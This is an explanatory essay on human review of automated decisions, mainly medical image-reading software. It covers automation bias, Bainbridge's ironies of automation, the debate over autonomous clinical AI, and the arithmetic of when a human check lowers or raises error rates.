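# Automated error detection and the case for human control

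## Errors, checks and automation bias

A patient who may be bleeding inside the skull has a CT scan of the head. Software analyses the images, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist looks at the scan and the highlights, changes the report if something in it seems wrong, and signs it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to explain human oversight of AI, in which people assigned to the task monitor a system and intervene when its output could do harm. Similar arrangements exist in benefits offices, banks, cockpits and chemical plants, and the law sometimes requires them. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people must oversee the AI systems that the act classes as high-risk.

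A radiologist's signature on a software-generated report makes a medical difference only when the radiologist alters the report. An alteration can add a bleed that the software missed or remove one that it correctly found. The signature also provides a person who can answer for the report, whether or not it ever prevents an error. This matters a good deal to writers on "meaningful human control".

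A human check is a person's review of an automated output or action, with the power to change or stop it. "AI alone" describes a system whose output takes effect without such a check. A hybrid is any arrangement in which a person and an automated system both contribute to the same decision, as with the head scan. The usual defence of the human check is that people catch the machine's mistakes, and the strength of that defence depends on how "mistake" and "catch" are defined.

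### Making, detecting and correcting an error

A diagnosis can miss a condition that is present (a false negative) or report one that is absent (a false positive, or false alarm). *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, defines diagnostic error more broadly, as a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem or to communicate it to the patient. By that definition, a correct reading counts as an error if it arrives too late or nobody tells the patient. Evaluations of image-reading software usually count only misses and false alarms.

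Misses and false alarms trade off against each other. A lower threshold for calling something a bleed means fewer misses and more false alarms, so a single "error rate" can hide a large shift from one to the other. The threshold can also be lowered only so far. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that every alarm takes effort to answer, and that most systems stop working if people must answer too many.

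Systems that act, such as autopilots and industrial controllers, make an operational error when they take a wrong action or fail to take a necessary one. For example, a self-driving car might brake hard on an empty road or fail to brake for a pedestrian.

Making an error, detecting it and correcting it are separate events that can happen in different places. The National Academies' report gives the example of a radiologist who sees nothing significant on a chest X-ray and a primary care doctor who looks at the same image and spots something that needs follow-up. The report classes this as a near miss because the radiologist erred but the patient still received an accurate and timely explanation. Alberdi and colleagues make a parallel distinction between the miss and false alarm rates of an automated aid and those of the person and the aid together. When the aid misses a target, the two together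 miss it only if the person does too.

People who notice an error do not always correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override it, but according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser could therefore see that someone was in the wrong category and still leave them there. Gaube and colleagues set different preconditions for monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, an overseer must have the right cues available, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and an action that can still work in the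 time left.

### What counts as the right answer

Counting errors requires a reference standard, an independent way of determining the right answer. In medicine, the better standards rely on later and more definitive information, such as surgery, a tissue sample or the course of the illness. Even these are imperfect, because a tissue sample can confirm a cancer that would never have harmed the patient, and this overdiagnosis counts as a correct detection.

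The standard is weaker for much medical software because it is human opinion about the same picture. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, published in 2025, examined how developers had tested commercial software for eye images. Across 167 test datasets, the reference usually came from experienced graders who looked at the same images as the software. One grader decided in 29 datasets, two in 43, and three or more in 41. No number was given for the rest.

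Suppose that in 10,000 scans the software is wrong on 200 and the graders are wrong on 500, that their mistakes are independent, and that every answer is either "disease" or "no disease". Both will be wrong on about 10 scans, which count as successes in the test because the two answers agree. They will disagree on 680, 190 where only the software is wrong and 490 where only the graders are. The measured error rate is therefore 6.8 per cent, although the software's real rate is 2 per cent. If a reviewer then overrules the software whenever the graders would have, the measured error rate drops to zero, while the real one rises from 2 per cent to 5.

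A model can also look accurate because it reproduces the historical biases in its reference labels, as *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing clinical AI, warns. The problem is worse when the AI or people being compared help to set the reference standard. The 2025 commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticised a study that treated the majority opinion on each finding as the truth and counted the AI's own output as a vote. People can gain the same advantage. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a 2026 comparison using archived images, the senior expert saw the anaesthesiologists' answers before setting the reference. The anaesthesiologists came closer to that reference than the AI did, but the paper acknowledges that this cannot independently establish that they were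 better.

Operational errors are often easier to score because identifying a collision, for example, doesn't require a panel of graders. Deciding whether a different action would have prevented the collision can still take judgement.

### Where the person stands

"Human in the loop" covers several different jobs. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes the strict sense, in which the person is an active part of the system's operating cycle, from looser ones. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of a benefits office where software extracts data from an application, compares it with other records and drafts a decision. An employee then approves or corrects the draft and signs it, and nothing takes effect until they do. The radiologist with the head scan is in the same position.

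When a person is *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while the person supervises and steps in if something looks wrong. For example, a bank's software blocks suspicious payments, and an analyst can review and reverse a block. A block stands unless the analyst reverses it, so the human check covers only the cases the analyst notices in time.

Another person, further removed from individual cases, reviews aggregate performance, including monthly miss rates, complaints, and signs that accuracy is drifting as the patients or scanners change. Gaube and colleagues describe this as systemic oversight. It overlaps with what policy documents call "human in command", where people set the system's purpose and limits and can suspend it. The reviewer can have software retrained or withdrawn, which may prevent thousands of later errors. But under this kind of review AI alone still handles each case,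 so the review doesn't help a patient whose scan the software has already misread.

An operator's job title does not show which of these arrangements is in force. The EDPS paper argues that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, and uses a borrowed term, "quasi-automation", for such cases. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), employees were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many of them, working under targets that rewarded volume, processed the notices without a proper review.

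In self-monitoring, the system itself or another automated component finds the error, rather than a person. A program might compare a finished report with a second model's reading of the same scan, or a controller might shut down a pump when two sensors disagree. Here too, detecting is distinct from correcting, because the system may find a problem and leave someone else to solve it. The EDPS paper gives the hypothetical example of welfare software that notices a conflict between an applicant's declared income and official records, then abstains from deciding the case and passes the file to a human officer. Abstention works only if the designers built a mechanism for it because, as the paper also notes, a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed.

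### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why supervising a machine is hard predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers who see operators as unreliable try to remove them from the system, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection and often the hardest ones.

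Operators have to take over when the automation fails. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a controller may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant fades too, and an operator who has not been running the process lacks the picture of its present state that a manual operator builds up over a shift. Yet takeover is needed when something unusual is wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

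The other task is monitoring, for which Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. So the plant needs automatic alarms, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm system is broken. The same question applies to every form of self-monitoring. Bainbridge also noted that good automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

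The irony that bears most directly on the human check is that the operator must verify the work of an automatic controller that the designers installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers had found inadequate.

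This argument is strongest for fast processes with fully specified rules. A radiologist with ten minutes and the original images is better placed to check the automation than an operator watching a reactor. Bainbridge acknowledged that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, or not building the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

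### Automation bias and its opposite

Bainbridge's operator fails through boredom and lack of practice. In the 1990s, psychologists described another kind of failure, in which a person can see the evidence but relies on the machine's output instead. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators studied pilots in simulated flight and called this failure automation bias. It is the tendency to follow automated output, or the lack of it, instead of looking for evidence oneself.

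It produces two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when people fail to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a well-known example, which Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, retell: its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A commission error occurs when people follow wrong automated output despite evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those who relied on it preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. (Medical writers also use "omission" and "commission" for any failure to do the right thing and any wrong act, with or without a machine. In research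 on automation the words have the narrower sense.)

Such cases do not show whether the automation caused the lapse, since inattentive people also miss things without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested this. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the hundred events, and six times it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The aided students missed far more of the six unprompted events than students who had only the instruments, and on average they obeyed most of the wrong instructions.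 The aid therefore introduced new errors, but over all hundred events the aided students still responded correctly more often than the unaided group.

People also reject good advice. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation* supplied terms the field still uses: misuse is over-reliance on automation, disuse is neglect of it, and abuse is when designers or managers automate without regard to the effect on the people who must work with the result. As an example of disuse, Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

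Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse of automation largely to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the target condition is. An alarm might catch 99 per cent of real faults and sound wrongly in only 5 per cent of normal cases. If one case in a thousand is a real fault, a thousand cases would still produce about one true alarm and fifty false ones. An operator who learns from experience to ignore that alarm will sooner or later ignore a true one.

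Alberdi and colleagues object to calling misuse "complacency" because the word blames the operator for what may be a reasonable response to the tool. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and found that it led some readers into errors on some cases, even when readers said they distrusted it. They suggest several ways the software could cause a reader to miss a cancer. Dismissing false prompts takes time, which leaves less for searching the rest of the image. A reader may also come to demand stronger signs of cancer before acting on an unmarked area. Telling readers to be more vigilant addresses neither problem. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, also treats attention as central. It describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention between tasks,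 and reports both in experts as well as novices.

How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of whether they accept its errors or reject its correct output. Suppose the software is wrong on three of 100 scans. A radiologist who corrects only those three reports agrees with the software 97 times and leaves no errors. A colleague who signs the three wrong reports and changes three correct ones also agrees 97 times, but leaves six errors.

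## The argument for removing the human check

Automation bias usually comes up in arguments for keeping people in control. If people defer to machines, a passive reviewer will probably let a wrong output through, so the reviewer needs an active part in the decision. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that recommends this approach for radiology. Radiologists would read the image unaided and record their impression before seeing the AI's answer, and they would train on the ways such software commonly fails. The researchers suspect that older mammogram software failed partly because radiologists relied on it too much or second-guessed correct first readings.

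The same finding can also support removing the reviewer. A radiologist who nearly always defers to the AI stops few errors, so the hospital pays for a check that gives little protection. Having AI handle the scans alone would also eliminate the reviewer's bias.

Removing the radiologist, however, does not correct the software's own errors. Suppose the head-scan software misses 20 bleeds a year and a deferential radiologist catches two of them. Without the radiologist, all 20 are missed. The hospital may have better uses for the radiologist's time, but two patients are worse off. Removal reduces errors only if the radiologist also overrules the software when it is right, which a radiologist who always defers never does.

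According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed. Critics of human oversight conclude that reviewing a consistently better system adds "noise rather than signal". Evidence that reviewers defer to the system isn't enough by itself to decide whether to improve the check or drop it. It counts most clearly against keeping a check in which a person signs off on everything with almost no examination.

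### Five premises

Anyone who wants to remove the human check has to compare three arrangements: people alone, a hybrid in which a person reviews the AI's output, and AI alone. The full argument for AI alone has five premises:

1. AI alone makes fewer errors than people alone.
2. A human check spoils at least as many right outputs (by making them wrong) as it catches wrong ones (by making them right).
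3. Self-monitoring catches enough of the errors that remain.
4. Test results hold in ordinary use.
5. Error rates settle the question.

The conclusion is that the human check should go.

Premise 1 rules out going back to people alone, but it does not show that a human check is useless. A proofreader can find misprints in a book they could not have written. Preferring AI alone to the hybrid requires premise 2, and a study that only compares doctors with software provides no evidence for or against that premise.

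If premises 1 and 2 are true, AI alone does at least as well as either alternative, whether or not it can monitor itself. Self-monitoring still matters because even the lowest available error rate may be too high, and because a new fault could affect thousands of cases before anyone checked. Adding more AI does not guarantee that the system can monitor itself. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 article in favour of AI "teammates" for doctors, cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual AI agents lowered diagnostic accuracy from 77.4 to 67.7 per cent.

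Premise 4 is needed because many of the tests use archived images, written cases or actors. Premise 5 combines two claims. The first is that nothing besides errors, such as having a person who can answer for the decision, justifies keeping the check. The second is that errors can be counted without weighing how serious each one is. A reviewer who catches one missed bleed and adds three false alarms may have saved a life even though the total number of errors rose.

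### When the software is almost perfect

Removing the human check is easiest to justify when the software hardly ever errs. *How Should AI Be Developed, Validated, and Implemented in Patient Care?* (Anderson and Anderson, 2019) discusses a fictional pathologist whose hospital is considering a program that looks for breast cancer in lymph node samples. The program reportedly finds 92.4 per cent of tumours, against 73.2 per cent for the human eye. The Andersons first imagine that it improves to virtually 100 per cent while people stay far behind. Pathologists could then leave this task to the program and spend their time where their expertise is still needed. Automation bias would no longer be a concern, since deferring to a program that is always right does no harm.

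At that limit, the premises about checking are more or less automatically true. There are no wrong outputs, so a reviewer who changes one can only make it worse, and self-monitoring has no errors to find. The Andersons also accept that error rates are enough to decide the question here, because cancer is either present or absent and patients care only whether the program finds it. They do not extend this to every machine. When a self-driving car must choose between hitting a pedestrian and injuring a passenger, they want people to understand the basis of the choice.

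At 92 per cent, they reach a different conclusion. The program and the pathologist may make different mistakes, so using both would seem to give the most accurate diagnosis. They have no data on the combination, and they do not say how close to 100 per cent the program must come before it should work without a pathologist.

They are also wary of the figures, because the 73.2 per cent came from one pathologist reading one set of slides. They advise treating a developer's own evaluation as an upper bound. Even so, they think using the program would be advisable.

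### Spine AI and the three criteria

Muyskens and colleagues (2024) argue for removing the human check before the software is nearly perfect. Their example is lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the passages for the nerves in the lower back, which can be debilitating but does not threaten life. A team in Singapore built software called Spine AI that finds and grades the narrowing on MRI scans. It draws boxes on the images, the radiologist changes any that look wrong, and the software then writes the report. One of its developers, James Hallinan, also co-wrote the ethical argument.

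In a trial run, the software performed about as well as radiologists who specialise in the condition. With its help, trainees and general radiologists raised their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.6 to 0.9, the same level as a specialist. Reporting time fell from about ten minutes to three. Singapore performs some 67,000 of these scans a year, so the software would save roughly 7,800 hours annually.

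Muyskens and colleagues divide care into seven steps: the first visit, the scan, marking out the anatomy on the images, grading the narrowing, generating the diagnosis, judging the prognosis and recommending treatment. They would drop the radiologist's supervision and parallel checks only in the radiological part, which runs from the scan to the diagnosis, and only if the case meets three criteria. The technology must be at least as effective as a human expert at the task, its errors must pose little risk to patients, and the gain in wellbeing from its speed, accuracy and lower cost must be high. They add that reading these scans is mundane and repetitive, so radiologists lose nothing important by giving it up.

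One objection is that people remain in the loop, because a surgeon still examines the patient, looks at the scan and decides whether to operate. Muyskens and colleagues agree. They want to remove some people from one loop, and they think this matters because it challenges the idea that people should never be removed. The developers of Spine AI had been more cautious, recommending that the radiologist stay at the centre and doubting that radiologists or clinicians would accept a fully automated system.

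The proposal uses a weak form of the first of the five premises, since it requires only equal accuracy, and it depends on the test results holding in use. It is based on time and money as well as error rates. The surgeon does much of the monitoring that the system would otherwise have to do itself. The proposal includes no claim that the radiologist's check introduces as many errors as it catches.

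### Testing the criteria

That gap matters if the three criteria are supposed to be jointly sufficient. Suppose Spine AI and a radiologist each misgrade 5 per cent of scans, but mostly different scans. The software meets the accuracy criterion. But a radiologist who caught half its errors and rarely changed a correct grade to a wrong one would cut the error rate to about 2.5 per cent, and removing that radiologist would double it. The results for trainees and general radiologists don't help here, because they show how well people perform with the software but don't compare that with how the software performs alone.

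Muyskens and colleagues could reply that they are arguing that removing the check is permissible. If errors do little harm and radiologists' time is scarce, saving that time may justify a few more misgraded scans. That position is reasonable, but it differs from the claim that removing the check reduces errors.

The accuracy criterion also covers only "the given task". A radiologist who checks a lower back scan for stenosis may also notice a tumour, while software that is better at grading stenosis can still miss everything else on the scan. Two American radiology bodies made this point when they urged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to hold off on autonomous image reading. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that they wanted software to match physicians at using context and spotting secondary findings too. Their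 view that such safety was "a long way off" predates current models, but the test is still a good one.

The criteria are easier to meet separately, in different countries, than together in one. The gain in wellbeing is greatest in poor countries, where patients can wait months for a reading or never get one, but the accuracy results come from Singapore. Muyskens and colleagues accept that the software needs real-world testing elsewhere. Their case for low risk relies on the surgeon, and they acknowledge that poor countries may lack surgeons.

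The surgeon is better protection against false alarms than against missed narrowing. If the software reports narrowing that isn't there, the surgeon will compare the report with the patient's symptoms before operating, but if it misses real narrowing, the patient may never be referred to a surgeon. A surgeon who reads the software's report can also be as prone to automation bias as the radiologist was, so the risk of deferring to the software has moved to a later step.

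Strangely, the low-risk criterion rules out removing the human check in the cases where fewer errors would matter most. Suppose AI alone would make 100 fewer errors than the hybrid in every 10,000 scans. In scans for spinal stenosis, most of those errors would lead to a delay or an unnecessary appointment, while in scans for bleeding inside the skull, some would lead to a death. The criterion permits removing the human check only for the stenosis scans.

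Restricting automation to low-risk tasks makes more sense as insurance, because it limits the damage if the accuracy estimate is wrong. But then the estimate's reliability should count too, and a rule that required stronger evidence as the stakes rose would serve that purpose better than a fixed ceiling on risk. Muyskens and colleagues come close to conceding this. They say that steeper trade-offs can make automation more urgent, and they point to Hong Kong, where by their account hospitals tried automated reading of head scans for bleeding without human review. Where nobody would otherwise read the scan, there is no human check to remove, and AI only has to be better than leaving the scan unread.

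### Autonomy already in use

Abramoff and Char (2024), in *What Do We Do with Physicians When Autonomous AI-Enabled Workflow is Better*, a commentary in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, begin from the rising cost of clinical labour and a shortage of providers at all levels. In their title, they suppose that an autonomous workflow is already better for patient outcomes. Accepting this means accepting most of what is in dispute, namely that the system does better with real patients than the arrangement it replaces. Comparing outcomes also avoids some of the problems with counting errors. The remaining question is what physicians should do.

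Autonomous diagnosis has existed in one area of medicine since 2018, when the FDA authorised a system now called LumineticsCore. It examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, the system makes the diagnosis without human oversight. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that in trials with 900 patients it detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. The manufacturer accepts liability, which is unusual.

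As with Spine AI, a person is still involved later in the process. The system refers patients it flags to an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm. A patient it wrongly clears is not referred, and the recommended retest is 12 months away.

### The 2026 *JAMA* article

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made a much broader case in August 2026, in the *JAMA* article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, came to this view late. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Vinod Khosla repeatedly predicted in the 2010s that AI would do 85 per cent of doctors' work by 2035, and Emanuel would reply that the work was too complex.

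The article argues that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. It predicts that AI alone will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Its most controversial claim, quoted in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), is that having people correct AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance."

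Proponents of removing the human check rely mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI and a review of 52 clinical studies. They offer two explanations for why human involvement can make results worse. The first is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in about three-quarters of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The second is that physicians who rely on AI lose skill. Proponents also cite chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and, by 2017, computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. Chess supports the idea that a useful partner can become a hindrance, but it is an unusually favorable example because a game has an undisputed result and the rules are the same in a test as in a tournament.

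In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), an interview for a health-care trade magazine, Emanuel argues that if AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, doctors who correct it have few errors to find and many chances to introduce new ones. In 10,000 cases, such a system makes ten errors. A doctor who caught eight of them but wrongly changed one in every 500 correct answers would leave 22 errors. This assumes that the doctor keeps overruling correct answers at the same rate even as the system improves. A doctor who learned to trust it would wrongly change fewer answers, but would probably also catch fewer errors.

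The *JAMA* authors and the Andersons therefore disagree about the wide range of cases in which AI is consistently better than a person but well short of perfect. With software at 92 per cent and a pathologist at 73, the Andersons expect the pair to do best, because the two make different mistakes. The *JAMA* authors expect the person to make the results worse. An older principle in medical computing holds that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls this the "fundamental theorem of informatics". Recent studies contradict it, with AI alone beating people who had the same AI to help them. But many of those people had never used advanced generative AI before, so the results may reflect their lack of training more than the best check that physicians could provide.

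According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the authors make one exception, for radiology. They think physicians and AI still work best together there because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Muyskens and colleagues took their example from the same specialty. The two positions are compatible if grading one kind of narrowing is much easier to automate than reading scans in general.

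The *JAMA* case rests mostly on the claims that AI is better than physicians and that the human check does net harm. It doesn't depend on AI catching its own errors, and Emanuel says that AI will make mistakes. The weak point, as the authors admit, is that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, so the results may not hold in use. Emanuel blames the lack of live trials on regulation, liability and payment rules that have no place for care without a clinician. This is somewhat circular, since regulators will want the trials before they change the rules.

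Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, raises a different problem. Decades of work on health-care quality have shown that better processes, such as gathering more information or following guidelines more closely, do not always produce healthier patients. Ranji cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The AI in that trial was assisting clinicians, so the result does not count directly against AI alone, but it does show why a lower error rate on a task is not yet "the best medical care".

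### Interests and reception

Three of the four authors have financial ties to the field. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, points out that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a health-care portfolio. *Automation Can Make a Doctor's Job Easier*, an earlier piece by Emanuel and Deitch on the firm's site, presents automation as the answer to the shortage of health workers.

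None of this makes the thesis false, and it matters most where the authors had to use judgement, above all in choosing which studies to count. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair reason given how fast the models have improved, but it would still be worth having people with no stake in the answer repeat the selection.

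Physicians responded fiercely. The oncologist Vinay Prasad had not seen doctors so angry in years, but he thought the central claim was "absolutely possible". The cardiologist Eric Topol called it unproven because the studies were not based on real-world medicine. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) accepts that AI given a curated set of facts will often outperform doctors, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he compares physicians to doormen, whose work goes beyond opening doors, and finds the argument too optimistic about technology and too dismissive of what else physicians offer patients. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that physicians make many deadly mistakes, including about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, so keeping them in the loop leads to deaths.

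Much of this disagreement is about how far the thesis extends. In September, Emanuel, again with Baker-Butler, made a more modest claim in the title of *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026). Even this claim matters for clinics, because many companies sell AI on the promise that a physician reviews every output. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) advises buyers to ask how that review will change as the models improve.

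### The medical associations

The main American medical associations reject autonomous AI as a goal. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist physicians' judgement rather than replace it. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant the logic and decision making of physicians".

In the same week as the *JAMA* article, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework for the physician's role. It makes physicians responsible for weighing evidence and competing risks in light of each patient's circumstances and preferences. As Advisory Board (2026) summarises it, they should also oversee the responsible use of AI and preserve clinical expertise in the next generation. Preserving that expertise has a practical purpose, as Emanuel also accepts, because hospitals will need doctors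 who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that several of the studies in the *JAMA* article were simulations and that not all of them support its thesis. He was disputing the step from test results to actual use. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the forecast looked four years ahead. Whyte also denied that error rates settle the matter. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he asks whether anyone with chest pain would really want an AI model to treat them in the emergency room. Here he is appealing to what patients want, and patients might want a physician even if the AI made fewer mistakes. The AMA has a stake in the dispute, since it represents the people whose work is in question.

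Whyte also argues that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. This counts against the claim that AI alone will provide the best medical care, but much less against the proposal from Muyskens and colleagues, who want to automate only the reading of a scan and leave the patient in a surgeon's care. If reading the scan isn't practising medicine, the AMA needs another reason to insist that a physician check it.

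## When a second check lowers the error rate

The second premise of the argument for AI alone is that a human check spoils at least as many right outputs as it catches wrong ones. Whether this is true of a particular check depends on three rates. The machine's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong before the check. The catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the check corrects. The spoil rate, f, is the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. The arithmetic is the same whether a person or another program does the checking.

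### The break-even point

Two kinds of error remain after a check. Some are machine errors that got through, which make up e(1 − d) of all outputs. The rest were right until the check changed them, and they make up (1 − e)f. The final error rate is the sum:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The check helps if it removes more errors than it adds, so ed must be larger than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives the condition in terms of the machine's error rate:

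e > f / (d + f)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 50 per cent of wrong outputs and spoils 2 per cent of right ones. These rates, like those in the examples below, are illustrative. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, 10,000 cases contain 1,000 errors. The reviewer corrects 500 of them and spoils 180 of the 9,000 right outputs, which leaves 680 errors, or 6.8 per cent. If the machine improves to a 1 per cent error rate, the same reviewer corrects 50 errors and spoils 198 right outputs. That leaves 248 errors, or 2.48 per cent, about two and a half times as many as the machine made alone. This reviewer lowers the error rate only if the machine is wrong more than about 3.8 per cent of the time.

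The reviewer is as good in the second case as in the first, but has fewer errors to find and more chances to make a correct output wrong. Emanuel makes the same kind of argument about doctors who correct a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

The machine error rate at which a second check breaks even depends on the ratio between the share of right outputs it spoils and the share of errors it catches, so a reviewer who catches fewer errors can be more useful. A reviewer who catches only 10 per cent of errors but spoils one right output in a thousand breaks even when the machine's error rate is about 1 per cent. One who catches 90 per cent of errors but spoils 5 per cent of right outputs does harm whenever the machine's error rate is below 5.3 per cent. A check that catches some errors and spoils no right outputs helps at any error rate above zero.

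The same arithmetic applies to self-monitoring. If the machine that is wrong 1 per cent of the time is given an automated check that catches 60 per cent of errors and spoils 0.5 per cent of correct outputs, the error rate falls slightly, to about 0.9 per cent. If a person then checks the results, catching 30 per cent of the remaining errors and spoiling 1 per cent of correct outputs, the rate rises to about 1.6 per cent.

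| Illustrative arrangement, per 10,000 cases | Errors before the check | Caught | Spoiled | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person checks a machine that is wrong 10% of the time | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| Same person, machine wrong 1% of the time | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |
| Automated check, machine wrong 1% of the time | 100 | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Second person, after the automated check | 90 | 27 | 99 | 162 |

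The automated check also has a break-even point, at about 0.8 per cent. If the machine improved so much that its error rate fell below that, the check would add more errors than it removed.

Researchers use the same equation to study language models that reconsider their own answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) divides this ability into keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, which correspond to 1 − f and d. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that if a model repeats the check and the two rates stay constant, the error rate moves towards the break-even point, f/(d + f), wherever it began. With the first illustrative reviewer's rates, three passes take an error rate of 10 per cent down to 6.8, 5.3 and 4.5 per cent, and take one of 1 per cent up to 2.5, 3.2 and 3.5. In five-round tests with eight models,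 the measured curves closely followed the predicted ones. The predictions would probably fit a series of human reviewers less well, because the errors that the first reviewer misses tend to be hard for the second to see.

### Counting errors and weighing them

In the 1 per cent example, the human check prevents 50 errors and introduces 198. If every error does equal harm, the check makes things worse. But suppose that a missed machine error does k times as much harm as a spoiled output. The check then reduces total harm if 50k is more than 198, which means that k must be more than about four. In general:

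k > (1 − e)f / (ed)

In head scans, the machine's errors might be missed bleeds, and the radiologist's might be false alarms that lead to a second scan. If a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the machine alone causes 1,000 units of harm in 10,000 cases, and the machine with the radiologist causes 698. The check more than doubles the number of errors but cuts the harm by 30 per cent, because it replaces a few serious errors with a larger number of mild ones.

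Errors should be weighted by their type, whoever makes them. When a radiologist deletes a correctly marked bleed from the report, the deletion does as much harm as a bleed that the software missed. If just 34 of the 198 outputs that reviewers spoiled were deletions of this kind and the rest were false alarms, the check would no longer reduce total harm. A hospital therefore needs to know which correct outputs its reviewers spoil, as well as how many.

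Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. However, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that when severity is turned into a single weighted score, a system can score higher than another and still be worse on the item that matters most, because good results on minor items make up for it. The paper therefore recommends a separate maximum error rate for each critical kind of item. Which items are critical depends on the use. For example, a wrong date is a nuisance in a search index but can be a legal problem when it sets a filing deadline.

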